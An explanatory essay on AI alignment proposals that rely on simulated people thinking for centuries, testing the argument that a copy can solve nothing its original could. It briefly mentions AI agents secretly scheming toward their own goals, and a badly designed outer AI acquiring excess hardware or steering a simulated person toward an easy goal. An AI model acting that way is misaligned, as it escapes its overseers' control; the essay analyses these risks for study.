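# Can a simulation of a person thinking longer solve problems the person cannot?

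## What it means to simulate a person thinking for longer

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, depend on a simulated person who thinks about a hard problem for a very long time and returns an answer. Suppose a researcher is stuck on how to show that a powerful AI system is safe to switch on. She suspects the problem would take her decades, but her employer will switch one on in six weeks regardless. Suppose also that a computer could run a copy of her. The copy starts with her memories, skills and habits of thought, has a quiet office and a library, and works only on this problem for what feels to it like a thousand years. In the sixth week, it reports whatever it has found.

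The copy is a simulated person, a computation intended to think and answer as a particular human would. Engineers might produce one by scanning a brain and running a model of its workings (a brain emulation), or by training a model to reproduce someone's recorded words or actions (a trained imitation). Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The thousand years are subjective time, the time the simulated person experiences, which can differ from how long the computer runs.

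### Why delegate to a copy

Someone who delegates a hard problem has to worry about whether the delegate wants the same thing and would recognise a good answer. The researcher has less to worry about when she delegates to a copy of herself. At the outset, she can trust its judgement for the same reasons she trusts her own, and colleagues who trust her can trust the copy for the same reasons they trust her.

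An alternative plan has AI agents do the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models such a plan as a sequence of agents. Many instances of Agent N work with human researchers to study how to align Agent N+1 and to estimate the probability that it is not scheming, that is, not secretly working towards its own goals. If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, and somebody has to establish this without a life history to go by. A simulated person has a life history, but how far it justifies trusting the simulation depends on how faithful the copy is, and on whether trusting someone at forty is any reason to trust her at a thousand and forty.

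The other attraction is that the designer can start without a theory of human values. Writing down an AI's goal directly would require saying what is good, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out that philosophers have not agreed even on the method of ethics. Indirect normativity instead specifies a process that would work out the goal. The example in EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, and a simulated person with plenty of time is a fairly concrete version of that. The designer has to describe the person and her surroundings exactly, but can leave the moral philosophy to her. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a goal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought the goal was inadequate as a solution to AI control, but precise and not obviously terrible.

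There is also the calendar. The people who need the answer may have a few years, or six weeks, and the copy has centuries.

### Speed, duration and number of copies

"Thinking for longer" conflates three quantities that a designer can set separately. The speed *s* is how many times faster than a biological brain the simulation runs. The duration *T* is the subjective time one copy spends on the problem. The number of copies working at once is *n*. The people outside wait for a time *T/s*, and the total labour is *n* × *T*.

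The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, he wrote, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours). Milan (2024) reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. The researcher with six weeks needs only the lower speed, at which a thousand years of work takes about 37 days.

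Speed by itself adds nothing to what the copy can work out. If the simulation receives no input while it runs, the same program on a slower machine goes through the same steps and reaches the same answer, though perhaps long after the deadline. A copy that depends on the outside world has to wait for it, because the world does not speed up with the copy. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copy would wait about 190 years of its own time for a laboratory test that takes a week.

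More time changes the content of the thinking. Over a thousand years, the copy can learn several new fields, give up on approaches that looked good for decades, and build on results that took a century to reach. It could also stop having new ideas or start thinking in strange ways. No human has lived long enough to show how a mind changes over centuries.

A thousand copies working for one year each do the same thousand person-years of labour as one copy working for a thousand years, but they need to run at only ten times normal speed to meet the six-week deadline. This works well if the researcher's problem breaks into a thousand cases that she could check separately, but if every result depends on the one before it, only one copy can do useful work at a time.

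*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, compares one fast mind with a group. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit faster than one. The guide tentatively concludes that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, though groups may have an advantage in bringing together people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one researcher would lose most of that advantage unless they studied different things. It is an open question whether alignment research mainly needs long sequential work or can be done in parallel. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, expects parallel simulated research to work well if the subject is broad, but warns that it may turn out to be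 deep and need a great deal of sequential work.

None of these quantities makes the copy cleverer when it starts. Bostrom has a separate category, quality, for minds that can do intellectual tasks humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* also reports his view that the different forms could ultimately lead to one another, so a fast mind might reach indirectly whatever a better mind reaches directly. By contrast, the standing objection to simulated people is that a simulation of a person, however long it thinks, can solve nothing the person could not. We can call this the "equal-ability argument".

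### Running the simulation or reasoning about it

In the researcher's case, a computer runs the copy through the whole thousand years and reads off the result. Many proposals don't require a full run. They involve an outer AI, which is the system that runs the simulation or reasons about its result, and then acts on the answer. An outer AI could follow the instruction "do what she would recommend after a thousand years" without simulating any of her thinking, if it could estimate the recommendation well enough. Similarly, an editor who finds a misspelt name corrects it without calling the author, because he knows what the author would say.

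*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* offers a mathematical comparison with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, but no computer will ever count those primes, because the bound alone has more than 10^30 binary digits. Mathematicians still know a good deal about the total without counting. The prime number theorem states that the number of primes below a large number *N* is close, in proportion, to *N* divided by its natural logarithm. For this *N* the logarithm is about 9 × 10^29, so roughly one number in 9 × 10^29 is prime.

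A full run takes an enormous amount of computation and produces whatever the simulated person concluded, mistakes included. An estimate may take little computation and may be available years before anyone can scan a brain, but it can be no better than the system that makes it. Unlike the prime estimate, which a theorem ties to the true count, a guess at what a researcher would conclude in year 900 has no such guarantee. An outer AI could mix the two methods, simulating the most important hours in detail and making rough guesses for the rest. It might also find that it cannot estimate well enough and start acquiring the hardware for a full run. If it were badly designed, it could take far more than anyone meant to give it.

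The choice also affects who solves the problem. Suppose the thousand-year answer is a proof that nobody has found. An outer AI that can write down the proof without running the researcher has, in effect, found it. The outer AI's ability then limits what the arrangement can solve, and the researcher defines which answer it should look for. The equal-ability argument applies quite differently to such a system than to one that runs her.

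### Solving problems and settling values

A designer might give the copy a specific problem, such as proving a theorem or finding a way to align a particular AI. The problem determines, at least roughly, what counts as success before the copy begins. Success is easy to check for a formal proof, because a program can verify each line regardless of who wrote it. It is harder to check for an alignment scheme, because competent people can disagree for years about whether the scheme would work, though that is still a question of fact.

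Alternatively, the designer might ask the copy to settle what she values, or what people in general ought to value. The answer could be a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number so that an AI can prefer the higher ones. Suppose two runs of the same researcher differ only in the furniture of her office. They might end with different proofs of the same theorem, and both proofs may be good. But if they end with different utility functions, it is hard to say what outside the two runs could show which is right, or whether either is.

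This casts some doubt on the idea that delegation needs no theory of values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that deciding what goes into the model of the brain is itself a value decision. One of its examples is hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and reason worse, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But human empathy seems to depend partly on the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, so there is also a reason to include it. After several centuries, a person simulated with hunger and one simulated without it could want quite different worlds.

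This is a strong criticism of using a simulated person to settle values, but it matters much less for stated problems. A copy who never gets hungry may be a better or worse mathematician, but that doesn't affect whether a given proof is valid. The equal-ability argument is about what a simulated person can solve, so what follows is mainly about stated problems. It also covers settling values where a design depends on it, as Christiano's does, because in his design the outcome of the reflection becomes the AI's goal.

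### Proposals from 2012 to 2026

- 2012: Christiano defines an AI's goal as whatever a model of a human brain would arrive at after centuries of reflection in a specified environment.
- 2016: Christiano gives the name HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", to a scheme in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who may consult further copies.
- 2020: *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes imitative amplification, a way of training a model whose theoretical limit is HCH.
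- 2022: Jermyn discusses "Patient Research", which asks a predictive model (a model trained to continue observed data, such as text, with what would probably come next) for the work of researchers who have spent thousands of years on alignment.
- 2022: The insulated goal-program gives an AI the goal of running a fixed program, which might contain simulated researchers with as much time as they need.
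- 2022: QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, uses a counterfactual, a world changed by intervention at one point, to ask what a person would have answered over a fixed past interval had the question been different.
- 2023: Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine how to use predictive models safely through conditioning, which means giving the model some observations as fixed and asking what follows from them.
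- 2026: *Automated alignment is harder than you think* models a research programme that relies on many instances of AI agents and involves no simulated person.

### What a designer has to decide

Before starting any design work, the designer has to assess the equal-ability argument, because if it is sound there is little point in building the simulation. If it fails, the designer still has to judge whether the problem needs more thinking time, since some problems need data or an experiment instead. The designer then has to decide what will do the simulating: a brain emulation, a trained imitation, or a model that predicts the person's future work.

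Whatever the method, the simulated person needs a simulated environment, which is everything they have besides their own mind, including surroundings, tools, information, company and rules. A copy with a computer and colleagues can solve problems that a copy in an empty room cannot. Over a long run, the designer has to keep the copy's judgement sound and guard against value drift, a change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed at the start. If the designer uses many short sessions instead, someone must choose how long each one lasts and what passes from one to the next. People outside the simulation then have to retrieve the answer and decide whether to believe it, and in the researcher's case they would have about five days to do so.

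## Testing the argument that a simulation can do no more than the person

It is easy to see why people find the equal-ability argument convincing. If a researcher cannot work out how to make an AI system safe, it seems odd to expect a program that thinks exactly as she does to manage it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A faithful simulation of a person runs the same mind as the person.
2. What someone can solve is a property of their mind.
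3. Therefore, whatever the simulation solves, the person could solve.

Premise 1 is close to the definition of a brain emulation. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to emulate first, says an emulation starts as an exact replica of the original personality, with the same memories, traits and values. The paper also predicts that emulation will lead to minds more intelligent than the brightest humans, so it accepts premise 1 but rejects the conclusion. These positions are consistent if the copy and the original are the same only at the start.

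The premise also assumes that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) assumes that everything in nature is computable, including the human mind and body, though he thinks his discussion seldom depends on this. If the assumption is false, the copy will be imperfect and probably less able than the original, which would hardly help refute the equal-ability argument. So it is fair to grant premise 1 and see whether the rest follows.

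### The practical version

The argument usually comes up as advice about where to spend effort. In a 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell Porter objected to handing the problem to simulated researchers when neither they nor the computers to run them existed. He thought people might as well start trying to solve it themselves now.

Porter expanded on the objection in a follow-up post, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*. He wrote the plan as a line of mock computer code, in which one function makes a causal model of a researcher and another queries the model for a solution to the problem of friendly AI (an AI whose goals are good for people). All the difficulty is in writing these two functions, and nobody knew how to write either. He also expected that nonhuman AI would probably exist before anyone could emulate a human brain, so he described the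 plan as "asking for a post-singularity technology to help you achieve a singularity". He wanted researchers instead to work out how people actually make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI.

Porter compared this with making an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists study. We would start by working out the worm's decision procedure, and he saw no fundamental reason to treat humans differently. But a simulated scientist, unlike a simulated worm, could do some of the research.

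Most of this is about resources and the order in which to do things, and it could be right even if the equal-ability argument is wrong. Porter himself allowed an exception for people who have very little time and enormous computing power. That is a big exception, because it describes the researcher with six weeks. He also compared friendly AI to one of the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and thought it might take a generation of work in several disciplines. If so, the researcher's copy has enough time for that work even though she doesn't. In a later comment, Porter guessed that alignment theory might take 20 or 50 years without AI, but that with AI, years of progress could happen in months or weeks. He was writing about AI in general, but he was relying on the same possibility of fitting decades of work into a short time.

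One person replied to the follow-up post that delegation was the only approach anyone had. He said he would want to know if working on the problem directly was more promising, and asked Porter to tell everyone if he found a way to do it.

People make a similar argument about AI research assistants with human-level ability. If human-level thinking were enough to solve our hardest problems, we should have solved them by now by hiring enough people. We haven't, which suggests that a simulated human would fail too.

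Past failure is some evidence that a problem is beyond human thinking when many able people have worked on it for a long time, but even then it can mislead. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637. By 1900, someone could have cited more than two and a half centuries of failure as evidence that the theorem was beyond human thinking. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and repaired a gap in it the next year with Richard Taylor. The proof used mathematics that other people had developed over much of the twentieth century. So human-level thinking can succeed over centuries at something no one manages in a lifetime. This example is weaker evidence about a single simulated person, because those centuries also brought thousands of new mathematicians.

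Employing more people also isn't always possible. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes human researchers as slow and scarce. He argues that AI systems that match top human experts at alignment research would let us do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster. An employer who can't find a second researcher as good as the first might still be able to copy her.

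### Adding time and resources

Premise 2 does not specify how much time or what resources a person has. Let *S*(*p*, *T*, *R*) be the set of problems that person *p* solves in subjective time *T* with resources *R*. The resources are everything *p* can use other than their own mind, such as books, instruments, colleagues and computers. For a copy, they are whatever the simulated environment supplies. Research involves luck, so we count a problem as solved if *p* would solve it in at least half of attempts.

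If *c* is a faithful copy of *p*, then for every *T* and *R*:

*S*(*c*, *T*, *R*) = *S*(*p*, *T*, *R*)

Premise 1 implies only that the copy solves the same problems as the researcher when it has the same six weeks, the same office and the same books. But the copy would be given much more time, so the relevant comparison is between what she solves in six weeks with her resources and what the same mind solves in a thousand years with the copy's resources.

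Suppose someone asks the researcher to multiply two 500-digit numbers with pencil and paper. The method she learned at school takes 250,000 single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, they would take about 139 hours, not counting the additions. She knows how to do it, but she can't finish it this afternoon. A copy running a thousand times faster, with a simulated pencil and paper, would finish the same multiplications in a little over eight minutes of outside time. Without paper, neither would probably ever finish, because they would lose track of the intermediate results.

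The example also brings out an ambiguity in the conclusion of the argument. "She could solve it" might mean that she would solve it with the time she has, or that she would get there eventually if time never ran out. Let *E*(*p*, *R*) be the set of problems *p* would eventually solve with resources *R*, given some finite time, however long. Then for a faithful copy:

*S*(*c*, *T*, *R*) ⊆ *E*(*p*, *R*)

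The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the first set is also in the second. One reasonable reading of the conclusion is that the researcher could solve anything the copy solves in a thousand years if she lived long enough and had what the copy had. That is true, but she won't live that long, and her employer will switch the AI system on in six weeks.

To conclude that the simulation is pointless, someone would need a much stronger claim:

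*S*(*c*, 1,000 years, copy's resources) ⊆ *S*(*p*, 6 weeks, her resources)

The premises don't support this conclusion, which would follow if six weeks were as good as unlimited time and the copy's resources added nothing to hers. The equal-ability argument seems convincing because its conclusion is true of what she could solve eventually, but the advice people draw from it depends on what she can solve in the time she has.

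We usually credit people with what they achieve after learning. A student who cannot prove a theorem in her first year and proves it in her fifth has changed a great deal, but we still say that she proved it. A defender could reply that after three hundred years of study the copy knows things the researcher never knew and is no longer the same mind, so perhaps its later successes shouldn't count as hers. But if ability were fixed by the mind someone starts with, nobody could become able to solve anything by studying. In *S*(*p*, *T*, *R*), *p* is the person at the start, and whatever she learns along the way is part of what *T* and *R* make possible.

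More time cannot reduce what the copy has solved if the copy records each answer when it finds it and later keeps the good ones. But a copy that finds a correct proof in year 3, becomes confused in year 400 and throws the proof away has solved less by the end than it had in year 3. Extra resources can also make the copy do worse unless it can ignore the ones that distract it.

### A copy without the internet

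The examples so far favour the copy, but it can also do worse than the original, even with far more time.

Suppose the researcher needs to know whether a particular safety test caught a fault in a model that another laboratory released last week. She finds the laboratory's report within ten minutes and has her answer after reading the appendices for three hours. Her copy comes from a scan made the month before. It has a thousand years to work in a quiet office, but its library ends on the day of the scan and it has no internet connection, so it cannot read the report.

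The copy knows how similar tests have turned out, and might estimate a 70% chance that this one caught the fault. After another nine centuries of thought, it might change its estimate to 72%. It still wouldn't know the result, because that depends on something that happened outside after the library ended.

In the notation above, this problem belongs to *S*(*p*, one afternoon, internet) but not to *S*(*p*, 1,000 years, office and old library). It doesn't belong to *E*(*p*, office and old library) either, so even unlimited time with those resources would not be enough.

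Extra time can make up for some missing resources. If the researcher looked up a theorem, the copy could try to prove it from scratch, because the theorem follows from things the copy already has. She might spend an afternoon reading a proof that took its discoverer two years. The copy might need two years, or twenty, to find a proof, but a copy with a thousand years would have enough time.

Alternatively, suppose the missing information is a six-digit code that someone chose at random. The copy can't derive it. If the simulated office has a lock that opens with the code, and each attempt takes five seconds, the copy can try all million possibilities in about 58 days. If it can't test a guess, its chance of naming the code stays at one in a million however long it thinks. Most facts about the outside world are less random than this, so the copy can often do better than chance. But thinking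 alone won't settle a fact if the copy can neither derive it nor recognise the right answer.

This case is a more serious problem for premise 2 than the multiplication was. A defender of the premise can say the multiplication shows a difference in speed, not ability. Here the same mind has vastly more time and still fails at something the researcher finished before dinner. So what someone can solve depends on more than their mind. Premise 2 is therefore false, and without it the argument can't get from "same mind" to "no more than the person".

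Hutter considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. Minds at that limit would differ only in their speed and the information available to them, and access to something like the internet would still improve their decisions. If information helps minds that reason as well as any mind can, it will also help a copy of a human researcher.

A designer might have a good reason to leave the internet out of the simulation, because any source of information could also be used to influence the copy. In a design like Christiano's, the copy's answer becomes the outer AI's goal, so an outer AI that could choose what the copy reads could steer it towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Isolating the copy prevents this, but also leaves it unable to solve some problems.

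johnswentworth's *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* gives a simple argument for simulating researchers, which is that they will do no worse than the real ones would have. The same caution applies to this argument, which is right if the simulated researchers have resources at least as good as the real ones'.

### Other differences between the copy and the original

Lifespan is the most obvious difference in *T*. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. A copy that keeps the same hours for a thousand years works two million, the equivalent of 25 careers. This favours the copy, at least for as long as it keeps working well.

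A copy that never rested would get about 8.8 million working hours out of a thousand years, more than four times as many as one working office hours. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists the ability to work without breaks or sleep first among the advantages that might help an AI improve itself, and *Uploading Brain into Computer* also describes machines with human intelligence that need no rest. But the researcher gets tired because of how her brain works, so a faithful model of her brain would get tired too. If the designer removes the tiredness, the copy is no longer quite the same mind, and it is hard to know in advance what else would change. Letting the copy sleep is safer and loses little time, since at ten thousand times normal speed a night takes about three seconds outside the simulation.

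Under a deadline, the copy gets more time to think than the researcher only if it runs faster than a brain, and an early emulation might well run slower. At a tenth of normal speed, the copy would get just over four days of thinking in six weeks, so the researcher would do better to work on the problem herself.

Colleagues are part of *R*. The researcher can ask one who has seen the mistake before, but a copy alone in an office has no one to ask. The copy could send messages outside, but at ten thousand times normal speed, a reply that took an hour to write would arrive after about 417 days of the copy's time. The designer could also give it other copies of itself. They would share its blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right, but they could make more attempts at the problem. Suppose the copy has a 10% chance of solving a problem on a given attempt. If seven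 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52%, which is enough for the problem to count as solved. Someone has to be able to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, though. The copies' circumstances or random inputs also have to differ, since identical programs with identical inputs would all make the same attempt.

An isolated copy also has no access to the physical world. It can run an experiment in a simulated laboratory, but the result will follow from the rules the designer put into the simulation, whether or not they match nature. Hutter similarly observes that people in a virtual world who are cut off from the outside and know the computations it runs on would have no reason to search for a theory of everything for that world. This lack of access is a disadvantage in chemistry or medicine. It matters much less when the experiment is a computation,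 such as training a small neural network, because the copy can run it inside the simulation if it has a powerful enough computer.

Computing power can favor either the person or the simulation. Hutter describes a virtual society with a fixed amount of it, where people can easily duplicate virtual objects but find it hard or impossible to build faster computers. The researcher outside could buy a better machine. Christiano's proposal instead gives the simulated person a hypothetical computer with unlimited computing power. The person could then write a program that lists every valid proof in a formal system, shortest first, and stops when it reaches a proof of the theorem they want. If a proof exists, the program will find it. The person only has to state the theorem correctly and write a fairly simple program, so a mediocre mathematician would be almost as useful as a great one. For problems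 of this kind, the researcher's ability hardly limits what the copy can solve.

*The Singularity May Be Near* lists some supposed advantages of digital minds that belong under neither *T* nor *R*, such as the ability to edit one's own code, near-optimal rationality, and new kinds of senses. A copy with those features would have a different mind from the researcher's. It might solve far more problems, but that would not refute the equal-ability argument, because premise 1 would no longer hold. A fair test requires an unedited copy that differs from her only in time and resources.

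### Four problems

The table compares the researcher and her copy on four invented problems. The researcher has six weeks, an internet connection and a laboratory. Her copy has a thousand subjective years, an office and a library, but no connection to the outside. The table also includes a version of the researcher who keeps her internet connection and laboratory and has unlimited time.

| Problem | Researcher, six weeks | Isolated copy, 1,000 years | Researcher, unlimited time |
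|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what another laboratory reported last week (a lookup) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Find out whether a new coating survives two weeks in salt water (an experiment) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prove a theorem that would take her ten years of thought | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find an explanation that depends on an idea she could never have | No | No | No |

The researcher solves the first two problems and the copy solves only the third, so neither can replace the other. At ten thousand times normal speed, the copy's ten years of thought take less than nine hours outside the simulation. The researcher could ask for the theorem in the morning, put the coating in salt water while the copy works, and have the proof that night.

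The third column makes the equal-ability argument plausible, because she solves everything the isolated copy solves, and more, when she has unlimited time and her own resources. An employer offered the options in the first two columns would still want both.

Giving the copy an internet connection and a way to order experiments would change its first two answers to "yes", though the salt water experiment would take a long time. Nothing in the table would help with the fourth problem, because the idea it requires is assumed to be beyond her. In practice, nobody labels problems this way. A researcher who has been stuck for five years may be halfway to an answer or may never find one, and may be unable to tell which.

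### What is left of the argument

The argument is correct that copying a person adds no ability by itself. A faithful copy with the same time and resources solves the same problems as the person and gets stuck in the same places. If she asks such a copy to check her work, it is likely to miss whatever she missed. Anyone who proposes a simulated person should therefore be able to say which difference in time or resources will make it useful, and why that difference would help with the problem in question.

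The argument is also right that there may be a ceiling. If a problem lies outside *E*(*p*, *R*), running the copy for another thousand years won't solve it, although different resources might. But a simulation can still be useful if the researcher's problem is below the ceiling and the researcher can't solve it in six weeks. Writing about machine intelligence, *The Singularity May Be Near* points out that undecidable problems (those that no algorithm can settle in every case) will stay undecidable, but that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

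Neither point applies to an outer AI that only estimates the copy's answer, because premise 1 is then irrelevant. Porter doubted that estimating would help. In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, he imagined telling an AI to act on the advice uploaded researchers would give after 500 subjective years, and the AI replying that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful. The respondent thought a probabilistic answer would be enough. He said people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and he found it suspicious to assume that a strong AI could not.

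Porter's practical objection holds if building the simulation would take longer than solving the problem directly. Suppose the problem needs *T* years of one person's thought, and a simulation that runs at *s* times normal speed takes *B* years to build. Using the simulation then takes *B* + *T*/*s* years, compared with *T* years for working directly. If the problem needs 50 years and the simulation will be ready in 40, a simulation running at ten thousand times normal speed does the 50 years of thinking in under two days, and the answer arrives about ten years sooner. If the simulation takes 60 years to build, Porter is right and the researcher should start now. Neither plan would meet a deadline ten years away.

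She can do both, because a copy made in year 40 would start with her memories. If she has spent those 40 years working on the problem rather than waiting for the simulation, the copy has ten years of thinking left instead of 50, and it can finish them in an afternoon and evening.

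## Judging whether more time would solve the problem

Before the researcher starts her copy, she wants to know whether she could solve her problem with more time or could never solve it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether there are any problems humans could never solve, but their arguments give her some idea of what to look for.

### Arguments for a ceiling

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would reach a single human insight in "a thousand years of doggy living". He called a human-level mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed, though he found it hard to say how. By this standard, the researcher's copy is only weakly superhuman.

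He still thought weak superhumanity could be powerful. In the same essay he imagines someone locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of their own time. The prisoner has an ordinary human mind and needs only time to use it. The researcher needs to know whether she is like the prisoner or like the dog, which more time wouldn't help.

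The dog is an imperfect comparison because it can't keep notes, so it loses what it works out from one year to the next, and it couldn't use a library. A human could build on earlier work over a thousand years. The example shows that some minds have limits that running them faster doesn't remove, but not whether humans have such a limit or where it would be.

McGinn gives a more exact version of this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans can grasp things that a monkey presumably cannot, such as the concept of an electron. McGinn sees no reason to think that humans can grasp everything, since our minds are also biological products with their own strengths and weaknesses.

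One of McGinn's examples is a mind whose ideas can only be copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never think about atoms or explain anything that depends on them. It could still notice that solid things melt and wonder why, but it would never find out. If he is right, the researcher can't infer that she is able to solve a problem just because she understands the question.

Closure in this sense applies to a type of mind, so if alignment were closed to human minds in general, the designer could not solve it by copying a cleverer person or running a thousand copies.

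McGinn thought the long history of failure to explain consciousness was suggestive but far from conclusive. He also mentions John Locke, whose example is a reason for caution. Locke, a seventeenth-century philosopher, believed that the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter are so closely tied to what we perceive. He now appears to have been wrong. The limitation he identified in how people form ideas was real, but physicists worked around it with instruments and mathematics.

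Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". Someone can have an accurate theory of a thing without grasping it intuitively. Physicists use the Schrödinger equation to describe particles correctly, and many would admit they have no feel for how a particle could be in two places at once. A theory can also be easy to grasp and false, like Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth. So when a problem baffles us, that is evidence that the answer will feel strange, but very little evidence that we can't find it. They add that this removes one argument for thinking some things are closed to human minds, but doesn't prove that nothing is.

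The researcher's copy might give her a theory of alignment that predicts what AI systems do but never becomes intuitive, even to the copy. She should count that as a success, though she would find it harder to persuade her employer with such a theory.

### How able does the person have to be?

In 2012, a reader of Christiano's proposal raised a more practical worry. A "village fool" in the simulation would presumably fail, so the scheme must require some minimum level of intelligence, and the reader asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent human is above it. The reply was about the outer AI, which has to be clever enough to work out what its goal definition means. The threshold for the person is still unknown.

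The threshold also depends on the whole job, which may include more than the stated problem. In Christiano's design, the person starts alone with a powerful computer and may have to create colleagues, organise them and keep everyone's values steady before starting on the problem itself. Another reader thought this was far too hard for one person. A designer can lower the threshold by doing some of that work beforehand.

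### The argument that humans have no ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is no such threshold above ordinary human ability, because humans are universal explainers who can reach any explanation that any other mind could reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, as summarised in The Deep Dish's *Book Review*, he argues that a creature either can create explanatory knowledge or can't, and that once it can, there is no limit to what it can explain. On this view, chimpanzees will never learn trigonometry, but humans could come to understand anything a more advanced civilisation understands.

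In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory. He says people can overcome those limits with technology, because any faster computer could also speed up our own thinking. If some aliens had a special piece of brain for concepts beyond quantum mechanics, Deutsch replies, that piece could only be a computer of some kind. It would receive and send signals, so an artificial device could do the same work and be connected to a human brain.

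Deutsch says the rest is software, which people can learn. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought that so many people score this low that the cause had to be software, and that all but those with brain damage could in principle learn, though some would first have to take in a whole culture of mathematics and logic. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to go through learning it.

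Patel found it simpler to suppose that people differ in cognitive power, and pointed to identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch said the cause might be some unknown feature of how adults treat children, which the studies don't control for. That seems a strained explanation for such a large correlation. But the researcher doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because a test score mostly reflects what someone can do in an hour or two. The researcher can't use it to distinguish a person who would take fifty years to learn quantum mechanics from one who never could, and only the second has a ceiling that matters for a thousand-year run.

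The more serious difficulty is that Deutsch grants the person any extra speed and memory that an explanation needs, including devices wired into the brain. An unedited copy in an office with a library has the time but not the devices. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and can run any program, and that neither is true of humans. We can't wipe our brains and load something else, so we may be stuck with some built-in way of categorizing the world. A limit on how much someone can hold in mind would then also limit which theories they can consider.

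Writing things down only partly helps with this, since seeing that two facts are connected usually requires having both in mind at once. People also get round the limit by inventing concepts. A student who first meets the derivative has to think about ratios, small distances and limits. A few years later she treats it as one thing and can think about equations that contain several derivatives. Nobody has shown how far this can go. It has worked well enough that I would not be confident that there is a ceiling just above present-day mathematics, but that judgment is about a species with many thinkers, and the copy may be on its own.

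### Following a computation and having the idea

Deutsch's claim about computers rests on a result from the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that logicians wanted an exact definition of an "effective method", such as the rules for long division. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions that, if followed without error, give the result in finitely many steps. A person could follow them with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proposed exact definitions, which turned out to cover the same functions. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer, can carry out any effective method. Conversely, a person with enough time and paper can work through any Turing machine's program by hand.

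In one sense, the researcher's copy can compute anything that a superintelligent AI can. If someone supplied the AI's program and enough pencil and paper, the copy could follow the program by hand and eventually write down the AI's answer, without needing to understand the steps. But this doesn't show that the copy could come up with the idea that makes the problem soluble, because an effective method, by definition, requires no ingenuity from whoever follows it.

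The copy could search for the answer instead of relying on having the right idea. If it can recognise a correct answer, it can check every possible answer in order. If the answer fits in 1,000 characters drawn from a set of 30, there are about 10^1477 candidates, far too many for any computer that anyone could build. The correct answer is still on the list, so no problem with a short, checkable answer is strictly beyond a person who can follow the checking procedure. Such problems may look impossible for the person, but they only require an enormous amount of time. A problem is truly beyond the person only if they would not recognise the right answer when they saw it.

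To judge whether more time would help, the researcher can ask whether she would recognize a correct solution if a colleague handed it to her tomorrow. She would for a theorem with a formal proof, but she might not for a claim that an AI system will stay safe in situations nobody has tested. In that case, the copy could discard the right answer in year 60 and never return to it.

Even a known method can take too long. A person can check whether a formula in propositional logic is always true by writing out a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false values. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* rows. At ten seconds a row and without sleep, a person with six weeks could complete a table for 18 variables, and a copy with a thousand years could complete one for 31. The copy has almost nine thousand times as much time but can handle only 13 more variables. A laptop could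 complete the same table in minutes, so for this kind of problem the designer should spend money on a computer for the simulated office before spending it on more centuries.

Mistakes are the other obstacle. The definition of an effective method assumes that the person makes none. Multiplying two 500-digit numbers in the earlier example took 250,000 single-digit multiplications. If the copy gets one in 10,000 of these wrong on average, it will make about 25 mistakes, with about a one in 70 billion chance of making none. It would have to check its work as it goes, for instance by doing every line twice.

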